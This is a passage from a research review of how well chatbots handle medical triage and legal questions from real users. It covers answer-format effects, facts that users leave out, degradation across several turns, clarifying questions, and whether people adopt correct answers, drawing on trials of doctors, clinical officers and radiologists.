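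The Macquarie team had a doctor check 24 replies, most of them hard to score. In a closer look at 15 disputed replies, the doctor always agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended, but the doctor's own view of the right level fell within the benchmark's acceptable range in only 6. Some apparent model errors may therefore reflect disagreement among doctors. The evidence is limited because the doctor was a co-author and the sample was small and deliberately difficult.

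Doctors disagree about the asthma vignettes. Ramaswamy told NBC News that anyone with medical training would send the patient to the emergency department, Medical Economics reports. The Macquarie team's doctor did not think D was the only defensible answer. The label is easier to defend in the version with test results, which include low oxygen, poor airflow and a raised carbon dioxide level. The other version has the same label without those results.

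The test's format does not explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. In the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, it chose D in only 3 of 16 variants of the asthma vignette with test results. The six models in the Macquarie study chose D in all 12 runs with the same prompt. The difference must come from the models, from how OpenAI configured its product, or from the changes between variants. Those changes are unlikely to explain much, because ChatGPT Health also chose C in the one variant that both teams ran.

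The Macquarie team suggests comparing its 16.7% with ChatGPT Health's results on the same four prompts, where one answer in four was too low. This comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better than it should, because on the asthma vignette without test results it answered D in the shared variant but C in the other 15.

### Two studies that point in different directions

The same paper contains an earlier experiment in which prose answers appeared to help. The team tested five models on 17 cases of its own, which language models had drafted under a doctor's direction. Accuracy was 63.6% with an exam-style prompt and 70.1% when the models answered patient-style messages in prose. In the later experiment, the corresponding change lowered accuracy from 81.8% to 78.7%.

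The most dramatic result came from the team's own asthma case, which it ran 25 times per model in each format with the same clinical content:

| Model | Chose emergency care by letter | Recommended emergency care in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

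Changing the answer format can raise the score on one asthma case and lower it on another, so the previous result alone doesn't show that requiring a letter answer lowers scores in general. On the Mount Sinai asthma case without test results, the answer was D more often by letter than in prose. With the original wording, it was D in 4 of 12 runs by letter and 1 of 6 in prose. With the patient's message, it was D in 2 of 12 runs by letter and none of 12 in prose.

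The team gives three reasons for the conflict between its two experiments, and the first two are plausible. First, the early cases contained less detail, and one of their patient-style versions left out measurements, whereas the later rewrites kept every fact. Second, the early experiment removed the answer format and the system prompt (background instructions to the model) together, so the team could not tell which had mattered. Third, the judges lost information when they reduced prose to a letter. That may well explain why prose scored badly in the later experiment, but it does not explain the reversal, because the team used judges for prose and read letters directly in both experiments. The models and their reasoning settings also changed between the experiments. The team has since withdrawn its general claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage, and changed a title that had named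 format instead of capability as the cause.

Smaller models show the same inconsistency. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) gave the 60 vignettes, in their earlier patient-style wording, to three models whose internal activity they could inspect. The smallest, Gemma 3 4B, scored 55.0% with letters and 71.7% in prose, whereas Gemma 3 12B scored 81.7% with letters and 71.7% in prose. Qwen3-8B also did worse in prose, though not significantly. Reassigning the letters among the four options raised Gemma 3 4B's score to 69.8%, so most of its shortfall with letters depended on which letter stood for which level of care.

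They also looked for the point inside the models where the format takes effect. While a model was reading a case, a simple classifier could pick out the emergencies from its internal activity almost perfectly in both formats. The differences appeared near the point of answering. This fits the idea that format changes how a model turns its reading of a case into an answer. But the answer instructions came after the case, and these models process text from left to right, so the instructions could not have affected how they read it. Altering internal features linked to the format changed at most 2 of 60 answers, so the researchers have not established the cause.

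### Changing one thing at a time

An evaluator should vary the wording, the format and the user one at a time before attributing a poor score to any of them. *ChatBench* does this reasonably well for format and user. Its letter-only and free-text conditions differ in how the model had to answer, and its free-text and assisted conditions differ mainly in whether a person held the conversation. The later Macquarie experiment varies wording and format separately but has no users. The Mount Sinai study varied the patient's circumstances but used one template throughout, so it cannot show how much the template contributed.

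Changing each factor separately from a single starting point can still give misleading results. When the Macquarie team compared matched responses, switching from letters to prose lowered overall accuracy by less than one point with the original wording but by almost six points with the patient's wording. The team found this difference only because it tested all four combinations of wording and format. The combinations were not perfectly matched, because the original prompt asked for an explanation along with the letter and the patient version forbade one. The models also wrote a new reply for each format, so the experiment cannot separate a change in their advice from a change in how the judges scored it.

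Converting prose to a category also matters in the Oxford trial. Participants read the chatbot's advice and then chose one of five services, whereas judges did this conversion in the Macquarie study. Some of the 12-point gap on the course of action may have arisen at this step. That part still belongs in the interaction gap, because a patient who reads "get seen today, or go to the emergency department if it gets worse" has to decide where to go. In a test without users, the result of this step depends on the judges' scoring rules.

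None of these triage tests let the patient reply. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) has the same restriction, and every message in it had to contain all the facts needed to choose the right level. The Macquarie team proposes scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that models can ask questions and every model that asks gets the same information. This would measure the effect of allowing questions without adding the unpredictability of a real or simulated user. The script would also need to begin with an incomplete message, because the Macquarie rewrites changed the patient's style but kept every clinical fact, so they didn't test how models handle a patient's omissions.

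## Questions that leave out the facts that matter, in medicine and law

Real users often leave facts out or describe them badly.

A person with insulin-treated diabetes has been vomiting since last night. They skipped an insulin injection because they weren't eating, and now their stomach hurts and their breathing is strange. This could be diabetic ketoacidosis, one of the emergencies in the triage tests. The case and the remark about food poisoning in this table come from *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*. The other messages are invented.

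| Elicitation error | Definition | What the person might write |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | The user leaves out a fact on which the answer depends | "been throwing up since last night" |
| Misdescription | The user reports a fact wrongly, or in words that mean something else | "a bit out of breath from being sick" |
| Misleading frame | The user suggests an explanation that points away from the real problem | "maybe food poisoning" |
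| Closed question | The user asks about the right subject but offers only wrong answers | "should i see my doctor tomorrow or wait till monday" |
| Wrong question | The user asks something whose correct answer would not solve the problem | "how long does food poisoning last" |

One error often leads to another. For example, a person who suspects food poisoning will probably mention what they ate but leave out that they take insulin. Omissions are also harder for a model to detect than misleading frames or closed questions, which it can challenge because they appear in the message. An omission usually leaves no trace, so the model has to infer which facts might be missing and ask for them.

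### Why people leave out the relevant facts

Experts decide which facts are relevant by working backwards from the possible answers. A doctor asks a vomiting patient about diabetes because missed insulin can cause ketoacidosis. A patient who has never heard of ketoacidosis has no reason to connect a missed insulin injection with the vomiting. People are therefore most likely to omit the facts whose importance only an expert would see, and asking them to "give more detail" doesn't tell them which details to give.

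Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LexPilot*, measured this with 16 undergraduates, eight of them law students. Each student read the claims and facts of 50 real Chinese civil cases, spending two minutes on each. After each case, they wrote to a legal assistant from memory, as if they were the plaintiff, and asked whether the court would support their claims. Legal experts had marked two details in each case as decisive.

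The law students included 86.6% of these details and the others 68.1%, although their messages were similar in length. Both details appeared in 79% of the law students' messages and 56% of the others'. Memory may explain part of the difference, since people remember better what they understand. Someone describing their own dispute would know the facts much better than these students did, but would still have to decide which ones to mention.

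An older experiment avoided the memory problem by giving lay people and lawyers the same facts and asking them to draft claims for a mock online court. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, report that the lay drafters conveyed the relevant details less effectively and sometimes confused the reader. Retired judges, who did not know who had written each claim, rated the lay claims lower overall, though they rated some lay claims highly and some lawyers' claims poorly.

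People who don't know which facts are relevant can also write too much. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harasta, 2025) studied questions that the public sent to a Czech legal assistant built on GPT-4. Some users who described their situation included far more personal detail than a lawyer would have needed. Kuk and Harasta assume that these users feared leaving out something essential.

### The same instructions, whole and in pieces

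Users sometimes supply a missing fact later in the conversation. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested whether models can still use it well. They split complete instructions from existing benchmarks across several messages. In a puzzle about a boy making snowballs, the first message asked only how long before he was ready for a snowball fight. Later messages added that he could make 20 an hour, that he wanted 60, and that two melted every 15 minutes.

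The team tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 instructions for writing code, querying databases, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. The models received each instruction whole, split into pieces listed in one message, or split into pieces that a simulated user sent over several messages.

With the list, models kept 95.1% of their original score on average, so splitting and rewording the instructions did little harm. When the pieces arrived over several messages, scores fell by an average of 39% relative to those with the whole instruction, across models and tasks. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths.

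To find out what kind of loss this was, Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times in each condition and scored each run from 0 to 100. They then calculated two quantities for each instruction:

- Aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores
- Unreliability = 90th percentile of the scores − 10th percentile of the scores

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap between its best and worst runs. When the instructions came in pieces, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart.

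The small loss of aptitude means only that models could still solve most of the problems some of the time. Suppose a model solves a pass-or-fail problem in all ten runs when it gets the whole instruction, but in only six when it gets the pieces. Its average falls from 100 to 60 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100, but its aptitude stays at 100. Its aptitude and unreliability would be the same if it had solved the problem in only three runs. A user normally has only one conversation about a problem, so the average is a better guide to what they will get.

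Laban and colleagues attribute the losses to models answering too early, filling the gaps with guesses, and then relying on their own wrong answers. The models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages, and wrote long replies that mixed their assumptions with what the user had said. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Even with randomness set as low as possible, unreliability stayed at around 30 points.

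On four of the tasks, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6 when a final message repeated all the facts, but it scored 90.9 when it received the same facts as a list at the start. A person who has gathered all the facts over a long conversation may therefore do better to start a new one with all of them in the first message.

The simulated user was unusually helpful in that it eventually revealed every fact. The conversation also stopped as soon as the model gave a right answer, so the model often had several attempts. But the simulated user did not correct the model's wrong guesses, whereas a real person might have. None of the tasks involved medical or legal advice.

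### Whether newer models have the same problem

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated four of the tasks with newer models and offered a different explanation. They argue that guessing early is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful and not evasive. Problems arise when the user adds another fact without objecting to the guess, and the model treats this as approval.

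They express the argument as a sum over everything the user might have meant:

P(response | conversation) = Σ P(response | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

The first factor is the model's ability to do a task once the user's intent is clear. The second is its ability to infer that intent from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that the second factor is the bottleneck, and that bigger models or better training cannot remove it because the conversation doesn't contain enough information.

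Their remedy is to have another model rewrite the conversation as one complete request before the main model answers. The rewriting model follows general rules drawn from a few examples, each of which pairs a failed conversation with the full instruction. These are the average scores:

| Model | Whole instruction | In pieces | In pieces, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
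| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

GPT-5.2 was much stronger than GPT-4o-mini, but it did worse when instructions were given in pieces. (The paper reports 92.7 for GPT-5.2 with whole instructions, but the model's four task scores average 91.1.) Rewriting recovered 20 to 24 points.

That recovery supports the claim that the models misread the user, but it undermines the claim that information was missing. The rewriting model received the same conversation and some general rules. It could not have restored a fact the user had never given, so the main model must already have had the facts it needed. The missing-information argument is much stronger where the user never supplies the fact.

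*Found in Conversation* (2026) also contradicts the claim that training cannot help. It trained five models, some of them small, to handle instructions given in pieces and concluded that the failure is "largely closeable", though its test had only about 100 instructions per task. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unclear how much of the problem remains in them.

### Vague symptoms in a first message

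Some facts come out only if the model asks for them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* presents four cases that begin with short, vague messages, including "leg sore maybe pulled it" and the one about food poisoning. Later messages reveal the danger. In July 2026, each case was run once on each of three models (OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6), and then once more with a short instruction.

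The instruction required the model to begin with the few questions most likely to change how urgent the case seemed, then challenge any unsafe plan, recommend a level of care and provide a summary that the patient could read to a clinician. The instruction did not mention any particular illness.

Without the instruction, the first reply in 9 of 12 runs gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions, and with it, none did. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because 8 of the 12 replies without the instruction also asked at least three useful questions. But those questions may come after several paragraphs about fluids and bland food, and a patient who stops reading before reaching them won't answer them. The models were more careful when the first message was "chest hurt", and all three began with emergency warning signs and questions.

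Models that asked questions first did not always ask the right ones. In further runs, a simulated patient gave clinical information only when asked. The vomiting patient's diabetes came up before a scripted message revealed it in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with the instruction. For the patient with the sore leg, a recent long car journey came up in all six runs. Every model recognised the danger once the vomiting patient mentioned the skipped insulin, so the models had the medical knowledge but did not look for the fact they needed to apply it.

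Four cases with one run per model are too few to show how often this happens. The researchers chose cases that began misleadingly, defined the safe response themselves, and had no doctors or benign cases for comparison. The difference between one run in three and none in three is also too small to show whether the instruction made the models worse at finding out about diabetes.

Models miss fewer emergencies when the message includes all the relevant facts. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, the chatbots recommended too little urgency in 23 of 415 emergency trials, or 5.5% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 15.9%). In all 23, the chatbot advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours instead of immediately. Results were similar when the researchers removed the triage categories from the prompt and asked for a one-sentence recommendation. All but one of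 the chatbots were released between March 2025 and March 2026.

The user messages in that study had a median length of 564 words, whereas the vomiting patient's first message had seven. The illnesses and the models also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of missing facts. Caution also partly explains the psychiatric results. Of 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent, and a chatbot that readily sends people to hospital will miss few emergencies. A cleaner test would remove facts from the same psychiatric messages and run the same chatbots again.

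### Legal problems in people's own words

According to Lou and Shin, about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases filed in American state courts each year involve at least one person without a lawyer. Developers and researchers often suggest that AI could help such people. Lou and Shin object that every legal benchmark they know of uses curated inputs prepared by lawyers, so these benchmarks cannot support the claim.

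*LegalBench* (2023) is a partial exception. Some of its tasks require a model to identify whether a post from a public legal-aid forum raises an issue in, for example, welfare law. These tasks test whether a model can recognise a legal problem in ordinary language, but not whether it can find out what the writer omitted. Lou and Shin's own experiment doesn't test this either. They added typing errors and irrelevant sentences about scenery to 100 exam questions, which generally lowered the scores of three small OpenAI models, but kept all the legal facts.

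A person without legal training may not realise that a problem is legal at all. If they do, they may not know that the answer depends on a date, a document or the place where they live, or what they can ask a court to do. An eviction shows how these difficulties combine. Suppose that in some invented jurisdiction a tenant has ten days after receiving court papers to file a written answer, and normally loses the case by missing the deadline. A legal adviser might write:

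> A tenant who is two months behind on rent received a court summons and an eviction complaint on 3 March. It is now 11 March, and the tenant has not filed an answer. What should the tenant do, and by when?

The tenant writes:

> got an eviction notice because im 2 months behind. if i pay half now can he still kick me out

The answer to the adviser's question is that the tenant must file by 13 March, two days from now. A model cannot work this out from the tenant's message, which omits the date and the place. The tenant also calls the court summons a notice, which could equally mean a letter from the landlord, and asks about part-payment instead of the lawsuit. A model could answer the part-payment question correctly, and the tenant could spend the last two days negotiating instead of filing.

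A better reply would ask whether the papers came from a court, when they arrived and where the tenant lives. It could also warn that court papers may have a short deadline, which would help even if the tenant never answered the questions.

The rule in this example is invented, but the consequence is realistic. According to Stanford Law School, American tenants who miss the deadline often lose by default and then face removal from their homes. Some learn of the lawsuit only when the sheriff tells them they are about to be removed. They may be able to file a motion to set aside, which asks the court to reopen the case, but a tenant who has never heard of this motion is unlikely to ask a chatbot about it.

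Real queries are often short. The Czech assistant that Kuk and Harasta studied received 3,847 relevant queries from 1,252 people between May and July 2023. Half were no longer than 117 characters, and a few were only a word or two, such as "rent" or "divorce". GPT-4o classified 70% of the queries as containing no facts about the user's situation.

Some of the 70% may have left out nothing relevant, since about 65% of queries asked for information about the law, and a question about what an easement is may need no personal facts. The totals imply that at least 196 queries asked for advice without giving any facts, though the true number could be much higher. Kuk and Harasta did not check GPT-4o's classifications. The assistant gave one answer to each query and could not ask follow-up questions, so users had no chance to add what was missing.

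*Legal Guidance in the Wild* (Mohseni and Spanakis, 2026) identified 972 ordinary chatbot conversations in which someone wanted legal guidance. In 31.4% of these, the request came after the opening message, and 25.3% involved more than one area of law. A chatbot therefore can't always recognise a legal problem from the first message, or assume that it belongs to only one area of law. A language model assigned the labels, and the two researchers did not separately check where each request began.

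These conversations don't directly show how often people fail to recognise a legal problem. Someone who complains about a broken boiler and never mentions the lease or the landlord's duties might not appear in the data as seeking legal guidance. Margaret Hagan of Stanford has studied the subject through interviews and design sessions with the public. Kuk and Harasta report that she expects many people to rely too heavily on AI explanations of the law, even after repeated warnings.

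### What clarifying questions recover

Models' replies rarely point out that a legal question is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5 the student-written messages that lacked a decisive detail. Only 4.2% to 7.3% of the replies stated that the information was inadequate, while 34.4% to 41.3% simply predicted the result. Another 27.4% to 34.7% gave general advice that covered different possibilities, which is a reasonable response to missing facts. The rest gave general advice that did not consider those possibilities.

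In one case, a farmer took a neighbour's sheep after it ate some crops. The police mediated and both sides signed a document. The neighbour later took 500 bundles of the farmer's cornstalks. The farmer didn't say whether the document gave the neighbour the cornstalks, but Kimi-K2.5 replied "you can absolutely sue".

Zhang and colleagues based their main benchmark on 432 real Chinese judgments. They created two consultations for each, one complete and one without the facts that were central to the dispute. Models had to predict whether the court would support, partly support or dismiss each claim. With the incomplete consultation, a model either predicted immediately or first questioned a simulated client for up to three rounds. The scores below measure agreement with the court, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" lowers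 the score more than confusing either with "partly supported".

| Model | Incomplete account | After asking questions | Complete account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |

By asking questions, Claude Opus 5 recovered 40% of what it had lost through the missing facts, Gemini 3.8 Flash recovered 30% and GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 26%. Eight of the ten models tested improved, and two did slightly worse. These 2026 models are far newer than those in the Oxford trial, though developers have since released others.

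Questions helped only when they drew out the missing facts, so a chatbot that asks more questions is not necessarily a better adviser. In a separate experiment, the researchers prepared conversations in advance. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 when the questions drew out the missing facts. When they drew out other facts, it scored 0.386, which was lower than its score of 0.431 without asking anything. The other two models in the table showed the same pattern.

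Finding a good question was also difficult. In about a quarter of cases, Claude Opus 5 failed to ask a relevant, answerable question even when the prompt required one and allowed two attempts. All the models tended to do worse in disputes over service and finance contracts, many of which depended on how much money someone owed.

These results are somewhat optimistic because the simulated clients had the relevant facts and cooperated fully, whereas a real client may have lost the contract or misunderstood the question. But the test was also artificially hard, because the researchers removed the decisive facts from every incomplete account, and a real person would sometimes happen to include them. The study covers only Chinese civil law. Another language model did much of the scoring, though it agreed with legal experts on 92.7% of the answers they checked.

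Legal-aid offices already have staff who ask such questions. In *Getting in the Door*, Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) tested whether a model could do part of this work. With legal-aid programmes in Missouri, they built a tool that lets tenants describe a housing problem in their own words. A model compares the description with a programme's rules, then accepts the case, rejects it or asks a question.

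The researchers tested eight models from 2024 or earlier on 16 short scenarios under the rules of three programmes, which produced 384 decisions. The most common error was asking an unnecessary question, which occurred 83 times. The models wrongly accepted 49 cases and wrongly rejected only 3, which fit the aim of not turning away people who qualified.

A legal-aid lawyer reviewed 11 longer conversations with GPT-4-turbo and found that in 7 of them the model failed to ask a question that would have improved the result. For example, it did not always account for how serious a flimsy door or lock could be. The researchers wrote the tenants' side of these conversations themselves, so conversations with real applicants might have had different problems.

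Unnecessary questions take time, and people may not stay to answer them. In Mohseni and Spanakis's sample, the median conversation contained two messages from the user. People might write more if prompted, but they may already have left if the most important question doesn't come until the fifth round.

### Missing trials with people who represent themselves

No known controlled trial in law compares a model working alone with people using it on the same cases, so the size of the interaction gap in law is unknown, as is any uplift. The evidence does support the narrower conclusion that people without legal training leave out facts that matter, that models often answer anyway, and that models predict court decisions less accurately without those facts.

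Individual successes cannot show how much chatbots help people in general. According to Futurism's *Pro Se Can You See*, California tenant Lynn White lost a jury trial over an eviction, then used ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity to overturn the result. White believes the appeal would have failed without AI. But people who win are more likely to appear in such stories, and by the time of an appeal, a court has already established many of the facts that a person might leave out of a first message to a chatbot.

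In a trial of an older kind of help, researchers in Arizona sent tenants a link to a website where they could look up their case, explore defences and fill in court forms automatically. According to the National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants*, this did not improve court attendance or case outcomes. Hispanic tenants who received the link were more likely to face a writ of restitution, an order that returns the home to the landlord. The website was not a chatbot, so the result may not carry over, but it shows that a tool with useful legal information can fail to help the people it is meant for.

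Stanford researchers are running a randomised trial of redesigned eviction notices, combined with text-message reminders and free online access to court documents (Stanford University, 2026). The trial tests a different remedy from a chatbot that asks questions. If the notice makes the deadline obvious, the tenant doesn't have to work out that the date matters.

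## Correct answers that people do not use

A chatbot sometimes gives the right answer even though the user left facts out, and the user then decides on something else. This is a failure of uptake, meaning that a right answer from the model doesn't reach the person's final decision. It happens after the right answer has appeared in the conversation, whereas an elicitation error makes that answer less likely to appear. Suppose the phone owner from the earlier example never mentions the new SIM card, and the chatbot lists five possible causes, including the right one, the access point name. The owner reads the list and buys a new phone anyway. Better questions from the chatbot would have produced a more specific answer, but the owner could have ignored that too.

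### Losses before and after the answer appears

Let m be the chance that the right answer appears in the chat, a the chance that the user then adopts it, and b the chance that the user is right when it does not appear. Then:

Assisted score = ma + (1 − m)b

In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it worked alone, but mentioned one in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Bean and colleagues put the share of final answers that named one at under 34.5%, a ceiling that covers all three chatbot groups. Taking that ceiling as the GPT-4o group's score gives:

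- If b = 0, a = 0.345 ÷ 0.657 ≈ 0.53
- If b = 0.2, a = (0.345 − 0.343 × 0.2) ÷ 0.657 ≈ 0.42

Participants therefore used a right answer about half the time or less. The lower estimate is probably more realistic, because some people would have recognised a cold or hay fever without help.

When b is 0, the assisted score is the product 0.947 × 0.694 × 0.525 = 0.345. The factor 0.694 represents the fall from 94.7% to 65.7%, and 0.525 the fall from 65.7% to 34.5%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and on that scale about 36% of the loss came from right answers not appearing in the chats and 64% from participants not adopting those that did. If participants had adopted every right answer in their chats, they would have scored 65.7%. If the right answer had appeared as often as it did when GPT-4o worked alone, and they had adopted it at the same rate as before, they would have scored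 about 50%.

The split is approximate. The 65.7% has a margin of error of 6.2 points, so the share lost before the answer appeared could be between 27% and 46%. That share depends on both what users leave out and whether the chatbot asks about it. Differences between the researchers' questions and the users' may also explain part of the loss.

The value of a does not purely measure adoption either, because a participant may have thought of the condition before the chatbot mentioned it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows how often people and models agree by coincidence. When doctors saw a wrong suggestion from an AI, they gave the matching wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations. When the AI produced a wrong suggestion that the doctors never saw, they still gave the matching diagnosis in 19 of 47. The difference was not statistically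 significant.

### Why people pass over a right answer

The Oxford chatbots usually offered several possibilities, and users had trouble choosing among them. Only 34.0% of the chatbots' suggestions were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers, so users chose only slightly better than at random. The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions on average and users named 1.33. Someone who shortened the list that much at random would keep any particular suggestion about 60% of the time, which is close to the adoption rate of 42% to 53% estimated above. This comparison of averages is rough, but it means that most of the loss can be explained without distrust, by users shortening the list without knowing which items to keep. They would have done better to copy the whole list, because wrong answers carried no penalty.

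Ranking the suggestions would not necessarily solve this. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors received a model's advice in different formats. When the model's top suggestion was wrong, doctors given a list of possible diagnoses followed that suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was correct. Doctors given the model's standard output followed a wrong diagnosis in 25% to 31% of cases. So a format that makes people more likely to accept advice can also increase the harm from bad advice.

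Distrust may still matter. Bean and colleagues suggest that even occasional mistakes could lead users to disregard a chatbot. Some of their transcripts contain obvious mistakes, such as the foreign emergency number, but the trial did not test whether seeing one made users less likely to accept the chatbot's suggestions. Some scepticism was reasonable because about two-thirds of the suggestions were wrong. One participant apparently held back information to check the chatbot's suggestions against it later.

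Two other participants seem to have judged the answer by its tone, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Judging by tone can lead people to accept a confident wrong answer or reject a hesitant correct one.

People may also ignore correct answers because they prefer their own opinion. Chang and colleagues list this as a possible reason why *ChatBench* users did so. Professionals sometimes favor their own judgment deliberately. A trainee GP interviewed for the German study *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* described using language models for ideas about diagnoses: "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded."

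Chang and colleagues also mention lack of effort, which may be less common when people have a real problem. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an analysis of 249,834 real conversations, found that users engaged more actively with the AI's output as the stakes rose, and that conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as those about trivial ones. But longer conversations don't prove that people made better use of the answers.

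### Failed conversations in ChatBench

In *ChatBench*, more of the loss occurred before the right answer appeared. Chang and colleagues examined the conversations in which users got a question wrong even though the model had answered it correctly by itself in all 50 attempts. There were more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o and 116 with Llama-3.1-8b.

| What the model told the user | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
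|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 36% | 23% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |

Only the top row represents cases where people did not use a correct answer. In 69% of the GPT-4o conversations and 58% of the Llama ones, the user's first real message did not closely match the question, which helps explain why the models failed on questions they could answer.

The 36% for GPT-4o is a share of failed conversations, while the 64% from Oxford is a share of the loss on a logarithmic scale, so the two are not directly comparable. The equivalent Oxford figure is the share of wrong final answers that followed a chat containing a right one. This is (0.657 − 0.345) ÷ (1 − 0.345), or 48%, with b at 0, and 58% with b at 0.2. Uptake still accounts for more of the failures in Oxford than in *ChatBench*, but the difference is smaller than the one between 36% and 64%.

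Several differences between the studies could explain what remains. *ChatBench* users could match the chatbot's reply to one of four options on screen, whereas Oxford participants had to choose from a list of illnesses, some of them unfamiliar. The Oxford study also counted the chatbot as right if it named one correct condition anywhere in the chat, while in *ChatBench* a reply that left several options open might have counted as "no clear answer". Finally, Chang and colleagues restricted this analysis to questions the model always answered correctly on its own, which probably excluded many that would have produced hedged or inconsistent advice.

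Users sometimes drew out answers that the model rarely found by itself. Chang and colleagues examined conversations in which a user working with a model correctly answered a question that the model alone got right less than 10% of the time. GPT-4o had given the right answer in 49% of these conversations and Llama in 43%. In about 10% of them, the model started with a wrong or unclear answer and reached the right one later. m can therefore be higher than the model-alone score, although it was much lower in the Oxford trial.

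### Doctors using language models

Even people with medical training do not always get the full benefit of a model. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, recruited 50 American doctors in late 2023 and gave them an hour to work through up to six cases adapted from real patients, with the history, examination findings and test results included. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. Each doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then chose a final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the whole answer without knowing which group the doctor was in.

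The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The interaction gap was therefore about 16 points, even though the doctors had a curated input that they could have copied into the chat.

Poor prompting may explain some of this. The researchers refined their own prompt over several attempts, while 29 of the 50 doctors had used such a model less than once a month, if at all. The doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the trial tested none of these explanations. The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4, which can quickly fill in every part of a long written answer. GPT-4's score came from only three runs through the six cases.

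A later trial in Kenya removed the need for prompting. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without GPT-4o. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The model read their notes as they wrote them and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which they could ignore.

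The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the GPT-4o group and 2.0% in the other group, and the difference was not significant after adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer. A panel of family doctors reviewed 1,000 of the model's red-alert outputs and judged about 92% to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed 19.5% of these outputs fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered the officers' choice to follow or not follow the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

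These figures measure uptake in ordinary clinics fairly directly. Uptake was incomplete but far from zero. Officers with the model had 1.71 times the odds of recording an appropriate treatment plan. It is unclear whether following more of the advice would have prevented treatment failures. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so the trial could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

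People who use more of a model's advice can also adopt more of its harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* examined 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. The model's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. Some of those notes may have needed no changes. The reviewers also found harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes.

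### Radiologists and overlapping evidence

An AI tool that reads X-rays needs no conversation, so studying one shows more clearly how professionals use its answers. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without an image classifier's predictions. They measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced specialists. The classifier was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their performance on average.

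When the radiologists saw the classifier's predictions, the average difference between their estimates and the classifier's shrank by 18.3%. This made them more accurate when the classifier was confident that the patient did not have the disease but less accurate when it was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. General distrust is not a good explanation, since only 16% of those surveyed afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate.

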